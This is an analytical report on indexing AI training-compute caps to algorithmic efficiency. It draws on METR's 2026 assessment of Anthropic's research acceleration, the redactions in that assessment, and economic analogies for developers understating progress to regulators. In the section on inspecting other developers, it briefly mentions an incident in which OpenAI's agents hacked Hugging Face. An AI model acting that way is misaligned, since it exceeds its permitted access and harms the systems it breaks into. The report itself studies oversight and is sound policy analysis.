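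Replacing a saturated test takes time, even if a harder one is ready. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The estimates improve only after stronger models come out. Revisions to an index also cause trouble. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a new statistical method for its capability index. Governments that had tied a cap to the old version would have had to decide whether to recalculate their base-date scores.

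Test saturation is a smaller problem for an indexed cap than for forecasts of the frontier. Regulators only need tests that separate models near the base-date level, and a test that the newest frontier models all pass may still do that. But regulators would have to keep running the old tests on new models trained with little compute, which most evaluators have little reason to do.

### Missing compute figures

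An efficiency estimate also requires the model's training compute. Developers of open models often publish enough to calculate it closely. For example, OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI used that figure to calculate about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including an allowance for post-training.

Efficiency gains in closed models are much harder for an outside observer to measure. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. An efficiency estimate based on GPT-5 alone would have the same tenfold range, equal to about two years of progress at 3× a year. Some of the evidence is also indirect. Epoch AI bases its figures for OpenAI's total research compute on spending projections in the news outlet The Information, and calls the figures "quite uncertain".

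For several other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. Those figures are useless for measuring efficiency because inferring them required assuming how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Epoch AI leaves them out of its main compute column, which is also blank for o1, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the flagship Claude and Gemini models of 2025, Epoch AI notes only that developers very likely used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

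The leading closed models of 2026 seem to have no public compute estimates. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but its counts include only models whose compute it can estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but total capacity doesn't show how much compute went into any one model.

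Outsiders can still roughly estimate the training compute. With Infobae's figures of 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, GPT-6 Astra would have taken 216 to 288 million chip-hours. The run would have used between 3.4 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips were as fast as H100s using a low-precision number format and achieved 22% to 30% of their rated speed, as Epoch AI assumes for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Both estimates would double if the chips were twice as fast, and halve if the run used only half of the chips.

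## What do developers keep private, and what can an inspector learn?

Anthropic knows how much compute it used to train each of its models, including unreleased ones, and how much it gained by changing its methods, while outsiders mostly have to guess. In 2026, the company let METR examine this kind of information for eleven weeks. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the report was published, so the public has to take much of this conclusion on trust.

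### What METR could see

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. The team held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones.

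thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. METR also saw how efficiently Anthropic used its chips and data, which staff had contributed to which advances, and how much AI agents spent on sample tasks.

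Outside estimates of E(t) lack this information. Compute figures from the developer would replace wide intervals like the tenfold one around GPT-5's compute. The historical efficiency data could be even more useful. If Anthropic had recorded how much compute its old and new methods needed to reach the same performance, an inspector could read E(t) for that company almost directly.

Anthropic withheld from METR a small number of relevant items that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR worked largely from Anthropic's own measurements, and two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for it. METR believes these two know more than anyone else about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made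 the assessment much better, but an inspector enforcing a cap would also want to repeat some of the measurements without the developer's help.

An earlier review shows how much depends on access. In May, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR judged the evidence in the risk report inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

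With much deeper access in the autumn, METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments. It found no significant ones, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. An inspector who had stopped a few weeks earlier might have reported something different.

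### How much faster Anthropic is improving

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of the earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, and some of the team disagreed with it.

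The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures performance on benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how the analyst handles the data. Other reasonable choices give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the figure for all developers is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

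METR lists further reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

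The choice of baseline affects any projection of a cap. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, a month before progress across the industry almost doubled in speed, according to Epoch AI. If both findings are right, Anthropic sped up again in late 2025, while outside analysts were still estimating the size of the first acceleration.

Training compute may have kept growing, but METR is confident that its growth did not accelerate and so did not cause the speed-up. Outsiders could hardly say this without Anthropic's compute figures. METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

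### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card, or technical document, that accompanied Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes new models Anthropic had not released.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the models' codenames and training dates. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR published results that included Model 4 on 5 November, within about two months of the end of its training. Outsiders usually wait three to seven months just for a model's release. If efficiency grows 10× a year, a five-month-old estimate leaves slack of 2.6×, while a two-month-old estimate leaves 1.5×.

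The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, and on its own could easily be noise. The unreleased models matter more for deciding what kind of acceleration took place. Their scores continue along the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old pace. thezvi notes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

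Regulators must adjust an indexed cap differently for a one-time jump in efficiency than for accelerating growth. If a single jump made training five times as efficient, they would divide the cap by five once and then return to the old rate of reduction. If efficiency were instead growing faster every year, they would have to keep lowering the cap faster, and a single correction would soon be out of date. A developer that keeps its newest models private therefore hides the evidence regulators need to tell which is happening.

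Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. That seems too strong, since Anthropic had already reported 1.7 without the newest ones. But outsiders could not have known whether including them would raise or lower that figure.

### Why a rate of index growth is not an efficiency factor

A regulator who reads that progress has doubled in speed might double the yearly efficiency factor, from 3× to 6×. This would be wrong, because the index also rises when developers use more compute. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k is how much capability extra compute adds. If training compute grows by a factor c a year and efficiency by a factor g, the index rises each year by

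k × (ln c + ln g)

Let g₀ be the old efficiency factor, and let r be the new rate of index growth divided by the old one. If c and k stay the same, the whole acceleration must come from g:

g = (c × g₀)^r ÷ c

For example, take compute growth of 4× a year, the average for notable models from 2010 to 2023, and an old efficiency factor of 3×, as Ho and colleagues estimated. With METR's figure of 1.9 for r,

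g = 12^1.9 ÷ 4 ≈ 28

The yearly efficiency factor would have risen from 3× to 28×. If compute growth had sped up by the same proportion as algorithmic progress, the new factor would have been only 3^1.9, or about 8×. The result therefore depends heavily on METR's finding about compute.

The next table applies the formula to several published acceleration figures. The last column shows the slack after one year if regulators keep lowering the cap by 3× a year.

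| Acceleration of the index | Basis | Implied efficiency growth | Slack after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result from other analysis choices | 3.8× a year | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 8.1× a year | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | Haiku 5.5 system card | 17× a year | 5.7 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate, with unreleased models | 28× a year | 9.4 |
| 2.9 | Highest result from other analysis choices | 340× a year | 110 |

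These figures illustrate how sensitive the conversion is to r, which is in the exponent. They are not estimates of Anthropic's efficiency. They also depend on the assumed growth in compute. An acceleration of 1.9 would imply efficiency growth of 15× a year if Anthropic's training compute grew 2× a year, and 64× a year if it grew 10× a year.

To calculate the real factor, an inspector would need Anthropic's actual compute growth, including compute used for reinforcement learning. The inspector would also need either the old efficiency factor, g₀, or the value of k on Anthropic's index. With k, the new factor follows from the number of points the index gains each year:

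g = e^(points per year ÷ k) ÷ c

The public estimate of k comes from Meta's models and may not apply to Anthropic's models or to its index, so the inspector would need a similar series of models from Anthropic. Anthropic may already have suitable ones, because developers often train series of smaller models to plan a large run. The smallest would score too low on hard benchmarks to help much.

Finally, the inspector would have to allow for any extra computation that newer models use to answer each question. METR's data on what agents spent on sample tasks would help.

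Even with all these figures, the result would only describe progress at Anthropic's frontier, on tasks that are easy to check. Regulators setting a cap would do better to skip the conversion and use direct comparisons of old and new methods near the cap. METR saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency that may include such comparisons, but its main published number is a rate of index growth, which can't be converted to E(t) without figures that Anthropic controls.

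### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their arrangement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Many of the findings did, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR could publish its main conclusions, index results that include the unreleased models, and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had received. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration. Some of the redactions are hard to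 describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

METR acknowledges that readers can't easily judge the missing evidence for themselves, compare it with evidence from other sources or reach their own conclusions. They have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal for questions this important.

Outside criticism has improved other estimates, such as MIRI's, whose author reran the analysis in response to a commenter, but only METR and Anthropic can reanalyze the redacted evidence. The evidence persuaded most of METR's team, even though a large acceleration would have surprised them beforehand. That gives people who trust METR a reason to accept its conclusion, but a rival government would probably want more than METR's judgment.

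Some uncertainty remains even with access to private evidence. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR still considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible. Under the assumptions used in the table, that range implies efficiency growth of 6× to 430× a year. An inspector who concentrated on measuring efficiency might get a much narrower range, but METR's assessment doesn't guarantee it.

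### Why publishing the evidence could spread the gains

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR worries about. He calls this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

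The commercial reason and the safety reason both favour secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Anthropic was also about to go public. Still, the concern that publishing a method could give others a roadmap is reasonable, because contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun gained far more from copying published techniques than from inventing their own.

An indexed cap makes this problem worse, because it gives rivals a strong reason to demand the evidence. Suppose the original cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and one laboratory has secretly tripled its efficiency, while a laboratory in another country still uses the old methods. Regulators learn of the gain and lower the cap to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first laboratory can still train a model with the intended 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, but the second is limited to a third of that.

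The second country has reason to ask for proof, since a false claim of progress would also have lowered the cap. A summary from the first country wouldn't be very convincing. Training code or a comparison described in enough detail to repeat would be, but the second laboratory could learn from either one how to triple its own efficiency.

Publication can also raise the efficiency that the index is meant to measure. Suppose one laboratory has a secret method that triples efficiency and another has a different one that doubles it. The best efficiency anyone can achieve is 3×, so the cap should be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both publish and the gains multiply, everyone can reach 6×, and the cap has to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The increase might be smaller because gains often overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

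Developers could reveal less by publishing only the yearly efficiency factor, which is all the indexing formula needs. A rival who learned that efficiency had tripled would know that a large gain was possible, but not how to achieve it. But a bare number is easy to dispute, and METR's experience makes it doubtful that a developer would release enough evidence to settle the dispute. Regulators could instead have inspectors examine the evidence in confidence, although governments would then have to trust the inspectors. thezvi supports another suggestion, that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, but this would do little to reassure a foreign government.

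### Extending the inspection to other developers

On 5 November, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, including its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The most useful figures for an indexed cap would be the growth in training compute and the compute that old and new methods need for the same result, which are also among the figures competitors would most like to have.

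An inspector would need similar data from other developers, because a cap based on Anthropic's efficiency would be too loose if another laboratory had better methods. METR calls its access at Anthropic unprecedented. METR's *Featured Research* notes that companies including OpenAI and xAI have also provided access and free use of their models. It also lists an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but that investigation covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not how much compute OpenAI's training methods save.

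The inspections would not need many people. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so three people could do five assessments of that size in about a year. Getting access to the data would be harder. Anthropic invited METR, decided what to withhold and had the final say over what METR could publish, whereas inspectors for a cap would need the right to see data that a developer would rather not show.

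## Would developers understate their efficiency?

Without that right, regulators would depend on what developers report, and an indexed cap gives developers a reason to understate their progress. If a developer reports that its methods have become twice as efficient, regulators halve its cap, but if it conceals the improvement, it can train with twice the intended effective compute under the old cap. Developers also have reasons to advertise fast progress, particularly to investors, so their reports could be too high or too low. Economists have studied a similar problem in planned economies and privatised utilities. In 2026, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public statements about its progress with what the company wrote in private.

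### The ratchet effect

In planned economies, a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so managers had reason to avoid doing too well. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets rise easily and rarely fall. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes this way of setting targets as almost universal in economic planning, and models a firm that weighs the reward for good results now against tougher targets later.

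A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns a bonus b for each unit produced above the target, and every year the planner raises the target by a share λ of the excess. If the manager discounts future income at a yearly rate r, one extra unit today costs b × λ ÷ (λ + r) in lost future bonuses. This leaves

value of an extra unit = b × r ÷ (λ + r)

With r at 10% and λ at 50%, the manager keeps a sixth of the bonus. With λ at 100%, which matches regulators lowering an indexed cap by the full measured gain, the manager would keep an eleventh.

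Managers can hold back without being caught because they know more than the planner. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model a firm that understands its own production better than the planner does, and a planner who revises the firm's incentives after seeing its results. In Laffont and Tirole's (1988) two-period version, a regulator sees a firm's costs but can't tell whether low costs come from ability or from effort. The regulator writes a new contract after the first period, so an able firm has reason to perform like a less able one to keep the regulator unsure of its ability.

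Laffont and Tirole focus on regulators who can't commit in advance and so can use whatever a firm reveals. A promise to ignore good results would remove the firm's reason to hide them. But regulators couldn't make that promise under an indexed cap, which is meant to respond to every gain they learn about.

The ratchet effect also appears outside planned economies. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies from 1931, 1952 and 1979 that found workers deliberately restricting their output. The paper also explains why outside measurement only partly solves the problem. When a firm installs new equipment, it can time its workers to learn what they can do, but this helps less if they keep improving with experience. An inspector measuring a developer's efficiency would have the same difficulty, since developers keep finding better methods.

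In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments on labour markets, but competition nearly eliminated them. Competition is less likely to help under a cap, because workers in a competitive market can leave an employer who punishes good results, whereas developers could not escape a worldwide cap by moving. If countries did compete for developers, they would probably offer looser limits.

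The evidence is also less certain for senior managers. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. The incentive to understate is clear in theory, but its size among AI developers is unknown.

An indexed cap would probably discourage developers from reporting efficiency gains more than from making them. A factory's extra output shows up in deliveries, so a manager has to produce less to hide capacity, but a developer can hide a better method and still use it on a model that it keeps for itself. If developers stopped looking for gains altogether, the regulator would be glad, because the cap would need fewer reductions. A planner, by contrast, loses output when managers hold back.

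### Price caps on utilities

Privatised utilities offer a closer comparison. From 1984, the British government limited price rises at British Telecom, the newly privatised telephone company, with a formula:

maximum yearly price rise = RPI − X

RPI is inflation as measured by the Retail Prices Index, and X is a percentage the regulator sets in advance to reflect expected productivity gains. X corresponds to the rate of efficiency growth in an indexed cap. The company knows better than the regulator how much it can save and earns more if X is low, so it has reason to argue that savings will be hard to find.

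British Telecom's first X, the yearly price cut required relative to inflation, was 3%, and by 1993 the regulator had raised it to 7.5%. If 7.5% had been right from the start, five years at 3% would have left prices about 27% too high, ignoring inflation. Mistakes about algorithmic efficiency could be much larger. If regulators assume growth of 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, an indexed cap will be 3.3 times too high after one year.

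Utility regulators usually fix the efficiency target, X, for several years, often five. A company that beats the target keeps the extra profit until the next review, so it has reason to find savings early in the period and to postpone them as the review approaches. Some British regulators later let companies keep each saving for a set number of years, regardless of when they made it.

Fixed periods suit utilities because the company gains only money before the review, and customers get lower prices afterward. Under a compute cap, a developer would keep effective compute above the intended limit, and regulators couldn't undo a dangerous model trained in the meantime. If regulators left a cap unchanged for five years while efficiency grew 3× a year, it would end up allowing 243 times the intended effective compute. They could instead schedule yearly reductions in advance, as RPI − X does. If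 they cut the cap to a third of its level each year, after five years it would allow about 4 times the intended effective compute with efficiency growth of 4× a year, but about 410 times with growth of 10×.

Regulators can also use yardstick competition, which means comparing similar companies and basing each one's limit on what the others achieve. A company then gains little by exaggerating its own costs, because they don't determine its limit. Yardstick competition works only if there are enough companies to compare. British law gives mergers between large water companies extra scrutiny because each merger leaves the regulator with one fewer company to compare.

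A third approach is to offer a menu of contracts, designed so that companies with different costs prefer different ones. Suppose a regulator offers a utility two contracts for the same work. The first has a cost target of £80 million, and the company keeps half of any saving or bears half of any overrun. The second has a target of £100 million, but the company keeps or bears only a tenth.

| True cost | Result under the £80 million target | Result under the £100 million target | Company's choice |
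|---|---|---|---|
| £70 million | £5 million gain | £3 million gain | £80 million target |
| £95 million | £7.5 million loss | £0.5 million gain | £100 million target |

The low-cost company picks the tighter target because it keeps more of its savings that way, and the regulator can tell from this choice that the company's costs are low. Britain's energy regulator used a menu like this for electricity networks in the 2000s.

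For a compute cap, regulators would need to reward a developer for accepting a lower limit, and the reward couldn't be more effective compute. They could offer money, faster approval or permission for more training runs within the lower limit. The reward would have to be worth more to the developer than the stronger model it could train by hiding its efficiency gain, so it might be very expensive if the developer expects its next model to bring in billions of dollars. Utility regulators can also correct their targets after seeing what a company spent, but a regulator who sees only how many FLOP a developer used doesn't learn how efficiently it used them.

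### One false report among five

Comparing developers seems the easiest of these approaches to apply to a cap. Suppose the original cap was 10²⁵ FLOP and five developers have each become ten times as efficient since the base date. The cap should now be 10²⁴ FLOP, but one of the five reports a gain of only 3×.

If each developer's own report sets its cap, that developer may use 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its slack is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3.

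Now suppose regulators set one cap for everyone, using the geometric mean of the five reports. The geometric mean multiplies the reports together and takes the fifth root, which suits quantities that grow by factors:

(3 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10)^(1/5) ≈ 7.9

The cap is then 1.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and every developer has slack of 1.27. The false report does much less for the developer that made it, but it also loosens the cap for its four rivals. To get slack of 3.3 through its own report alone, the developer would have to report a factor of 0.024, and no regulator would believe that its methods had become about 41 times less efficient since the base date.

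Comparing developers' reports protects the cap less well as more of them understate their efficiency. The next table shows the slack if some of the five developers report 3× and the others truthfully report 10×. It also shows the slack if regulators use the median or the highest report instead.

| Developers reporting 3× | Slack with geometric mean | Slack with median | Slack with highest report |
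|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With the median, one or two false reports have no effect, but three determine the result. With the highest report, one honest developer is enough to keep the cap right, but an exaggerated report can make it far too tight. If one developer claims 100× and regulators believe it, the cap falls to a tenth of the correct level. A developer with too few chips to reach the cap might do this to hold back larger rivals without limiting its own training.

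Regulators could also follow the yardstick approach more closely and calculate each developer's cap from the other four reports. The developer that reported 3× would then get the correct cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, while its rivals would each have slack of 1.35, so understating would help only its competitors. But overstating would tighten only the competitors' caps, which would give developers a reason to overstate instead.

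None of these rules works if all five developers understate by the same factor. The reports would match, and slack would be 3.3 whichever average regulators used. Developers could do this without conspiring, because each has the same incentive and, after a few rounds of reporting, could see that the others were also reporting low figures. There are only a handful of leading developers, so few would need to understate to produce this result.

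The example also assumes that all five developers are equally efficient. Suppose their true gains are 10×, 5×, 5×, 3× and 3×, and everyone reports honestly. A cap based on the geometric mean, 4.7×, is 2.1 times too loose for the most efficient developer and 1.6 times too tight for the two least efficient. If the cap is meant to keep everyone below a given capability, regulators should use the highest true gain. They can't treat an unusually low report as proof of dishonesty, because models released at about the same time sometimes differ severalfold in training efficiency, as GPT-5 and Grok 4 did.

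### Reasons to report fast progress

Investors pay more for shares in a company whose technology is improving quickly, customers prefer a supplier whose products will stay ahead, and researchers want to work where progress is happening. Anthropic had all these reasons to publicize its progress in the autumn of 2026. It had filed its registration document for a share sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. KSL reported that the sale might be the biggest initial public offering ever.

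Anthropic has published figures that make its progress look fast. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index of how much of the company's research its AI systems do. The share of work in which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic called on other developers to publish comparable figures, but acknowledged that there is no standard method. The index doesn't measure how much compute the company saved, but a developer trying to look slow wouldn't have published it.

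A developer can also want policymakers to know that progress is fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid improvement supports his case. This reason might no longer hold under an indexed cap, because the same evidence would lower Anthropic's own limit.

US securities law discourages a company from exaggerating to investors. Shareholders and the authorities can bring cases over false or misleading statements that would matter to an investor. The law does less to prevent understatement. It doesn't generally require a company to publish a figure like E(t), and a cautious lawyer would recommend claiming less. A listed developer would still take a risk if it told investors that its training had become ten times as efficient but told the regulator that it had become only three times as efficient.

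A company's statements to investors can reveal that a regulator's estimate is wrong. In 1994, Britain's electricity regulator set new price caps for the regional distribution companies. One of them, Northern Electric, then fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders payouts so large that they showed the caps were too generous. The regulator reopened the review and tightened the caps in 1995. A compute regulator could use developers' public claims in the same way. If inspectors know how many FLOP a run used, an announcement that the resulting model is much better than an earlier model trained with the same compute implies an efficiency gain. This wouldn't help with models that a developer never announces.

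Some developers may also have less to gain from hiding their efficiency, because a looser cap helps their rivals too. Suppose the leading developer has become 10 times as efficient and its rivals 3 times, all under the same cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If regulators divide the cap by 10, the leader can train with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute and its rivals with 3 × 10²⁴. If the leader persuades regulators to divide by 3 instead, it gets 3.3 × 10²⁵ and its rivals get 10²⁵. The leader is 3.3 times ahead in both cases. A company that only wants to stay ahead therefore has little reason to lie, but one that wants the most capable model possible still has an incentive to.

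### Anthropic's public and private figures

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) indicates how a developer describes its own speed. METR read both the public version and a private one as part of the assessment described in the previous section.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", compared with how fast the work would go without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

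KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a simple check for false statements would probably have passed it. The sentence misled readers by leaving out how close the estimate was to 2 and how easily the true figure could be higher.

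That omission could matter a great deal for a cap. Suppose a regulator converted the public wording into an acceleration of 1.5 when the better figure was 1.97, and suppose both figures describe growth in a capability index, which is not quite what Anthropic was estimating. If compute grows 4× a year and the old efficiency factor was 3×, as assumed earlier, an acceleration of 1.5 implies efficiency growth of about 10× a year, and 1.97 implies about 33×. Slack after one year would be a factor of 3.2, almost as much as in the example of the developer that reports 3× instead of 10×. Regulators would therefore need a number with an interval, because a phrase like "significantly faster" covers too wide a range.

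Even without a cap, Anthropic had a stake in the August figure. The company's safety rules include an early warning threshold for AI systems that automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic both sets the threshold and reports on whether the company has reached it, and it had updated the threshold since its previous risk report. Under an indexed cap, regulators would set the rule, but they would still need the developer's evidence to apply it.

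Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR, said that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the statement, published by ETV Bharat, he also said that Anthropic had begun the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. A company that thinks its central estimate is probably too high has an honest reason to say "not yet" in public. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, and nobody outside the company could have made the comparison without it.

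METR had also criticized the February risk report, and not only for the miscounted survey answer. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a possible large acceleration before AI systems could do the research entirely by themselves. Both problems made the risk look smaller. But METR accepted the overall conclusion about risk both times. The miscount may have been accidental, and two reports from one company are too few to establish a pattern.

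No compute cap was in force in August, so the difference between the two versions can't show how developers would respond to one. Anthropic's motive is also unclear. It may have worried about helping competitors, disagreed internally about the evidence or chosen its words carelessly. The case does show that a developer's public account can understate its progress even when the company is about to sell shares and has good reason to appear to be advancing quickly. An indexed cap would also directly penalize developers for reporting a gain.

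## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Even if every developer reported honestly, regulators would have to estimate how much efficiency will grow before they next revise the cap. They can do this well if the growth rate is steady, however high it is. But if AI systems do more of the research, each generation may help find better methods faster than the one before, and an estimate based on the last measured rate would then be too low.

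### Why a changing rate is worse than a high one

Efficiency gains are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A gain of 0.25 orders of magnitude multiplies efficiency by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Two such gains in a year multiply it by about 3.2, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Suppose regulators revise the cap every six months, and efficiency has been growing by 0.25 orders of magnitude between revisions. Each time, they measure efficiency perfectly and set the cap low enough to allow for another gain as large as the last one. While growth is steady, the cap is exactly right at the end of each six-month period. This would be true even if efficiency grew by 2 orders of magnitude per period, or 10,000× a year.

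Now suppose the gain starts to double every half-year, to 0.5, then 1, then 2. At the end of each half-year,

slack = 10^(actual gain − previous gain)

With an original cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulators get these results:

| Half-year | Gain allowed for | Actual gain | Cap in force, in FLOP | Correct cap at the end, in FLOP | Slack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
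| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 3.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 10 |

The cap is also too tight at the start of each half-year, because regulators have already allowed for gains that developers haven't made yet. In the third half-year, it goes from ten times too tight to ten times too loose. If the measurements were also six months old, the cap would be 100 times too loose at the end of that half-year.

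Regulators could assume that the gain will keep doubling, which would work until the acceleration stopped. If they allowed for a gain of 4 orders of magnitude in the fourth half-year and the actual gain was 2 again, the cap would be 100 times too tight.

The doubling is only an assumption, and there is no evidence yet of anything that fast. The earlier conversion of METR's estimate for Anthropic implied that efficiency growth rose from 3× to 28× a year. If that rise had happened all at once, regulators who allowed for 3× would have had slack of about 3 after six months. If the rate then stayed at 28×, they would have corrected the error at the next revision. The size of the acceleration so far therefore matters less to a cap than whether it will continue, which depends on its cause.

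### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR concluded that Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research likely accounts for most of its current acceleration. METR is quite uncertain about this and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. If AI now accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, rather than at twice that rate.

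For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

Most direct evidence about AI's contribution comes from asking people. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Staff using an older model, Claude Mythos 5, had reported half that a few months earlier. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Some employees probably overestimated the benefit, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

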